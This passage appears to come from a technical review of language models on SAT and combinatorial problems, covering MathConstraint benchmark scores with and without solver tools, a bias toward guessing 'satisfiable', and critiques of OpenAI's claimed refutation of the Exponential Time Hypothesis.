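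### Code, solvers and answer checking

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools help language models on 329 combinatorial problems of 39 types. A model had to give a valid solution or correctly report that none existed. With tools, it could run Python and call general SAT solvers in up to eight rounds. The first column below measures only whether the model correctly judged if a solution existed.

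| Model | Yes or no correct, no tools | Full answer correct, no tools | Full answer correct, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.7% | 39.5% | 36.5% |

Claude Sonnet scored 72.0%, but always answering "yes" would score 69.3%, the share of problems that have a solution. Requiring a valid solution exposes this kind of guessing. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports a similar bias in Llama 3.3, which called 88.3% of unsatisfiable instances satisfiable.

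Sonnet's gain of 52 points with tools suggests that it interpreted most of the problems correctly but could not carry out the search in text. It ran without extended reasoning, which probably made the gain larger. The benchmark also includes only problems that at least one leading model failed, so the scores without tools are lower than they would be on an unselected set. GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly lower with tools, so they don't help every model.

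The number of tool calls also affects scores. When Pati and colleagues cut off the recorded runs after four rounds instead of eight, scores fell by up to 37 points. Models that knew they had only four rounds might have worked more efficiently.

A language model that calls a solver has a weaker guarantee of correctness than a network that guides CaDiCaL's choices, because the model may translate the problem wrongly. The solver's answer is then correct for the formula it received but not necessarily for the original problem. Checking a proposed solution against the original conditions catches many of these mistakes. If the solver reports that no solution exists, there is no solution to check, so a wrongly added constraint can go unnoticed.

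### Solving open problems

Language models have also solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that another model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

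The models can't have memorised these solutions, because nobody had found them before. But a model can solve an open problem with one correct proof after many failed attempts, whereas its accuracy on a family of formulas depends on every answer. A model could therefore prove a new theorem and still judge 75-variable formulas by their number of clauses, and errors on renamed formulas wouldn't make its proofs less valid. Finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature in a family of instances requires changing that feature in instances of that family.

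The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI published a claimed refutation by one of its models, based on an algorithm whose running time is meant to grow more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ > 0, though still much faster than any polynomial. OpenAI reports that the proof checker Lean verified a weaker bound, which would also refute the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, but does not judge the proof. Szeider also calculates that the algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, find that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof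 guarantees no speed-up at any size that anyone could write down. Even if the refutation holds, it therefore gives a language model no faster way to solve a 75-variable formula, which MiniSat can solve easily.
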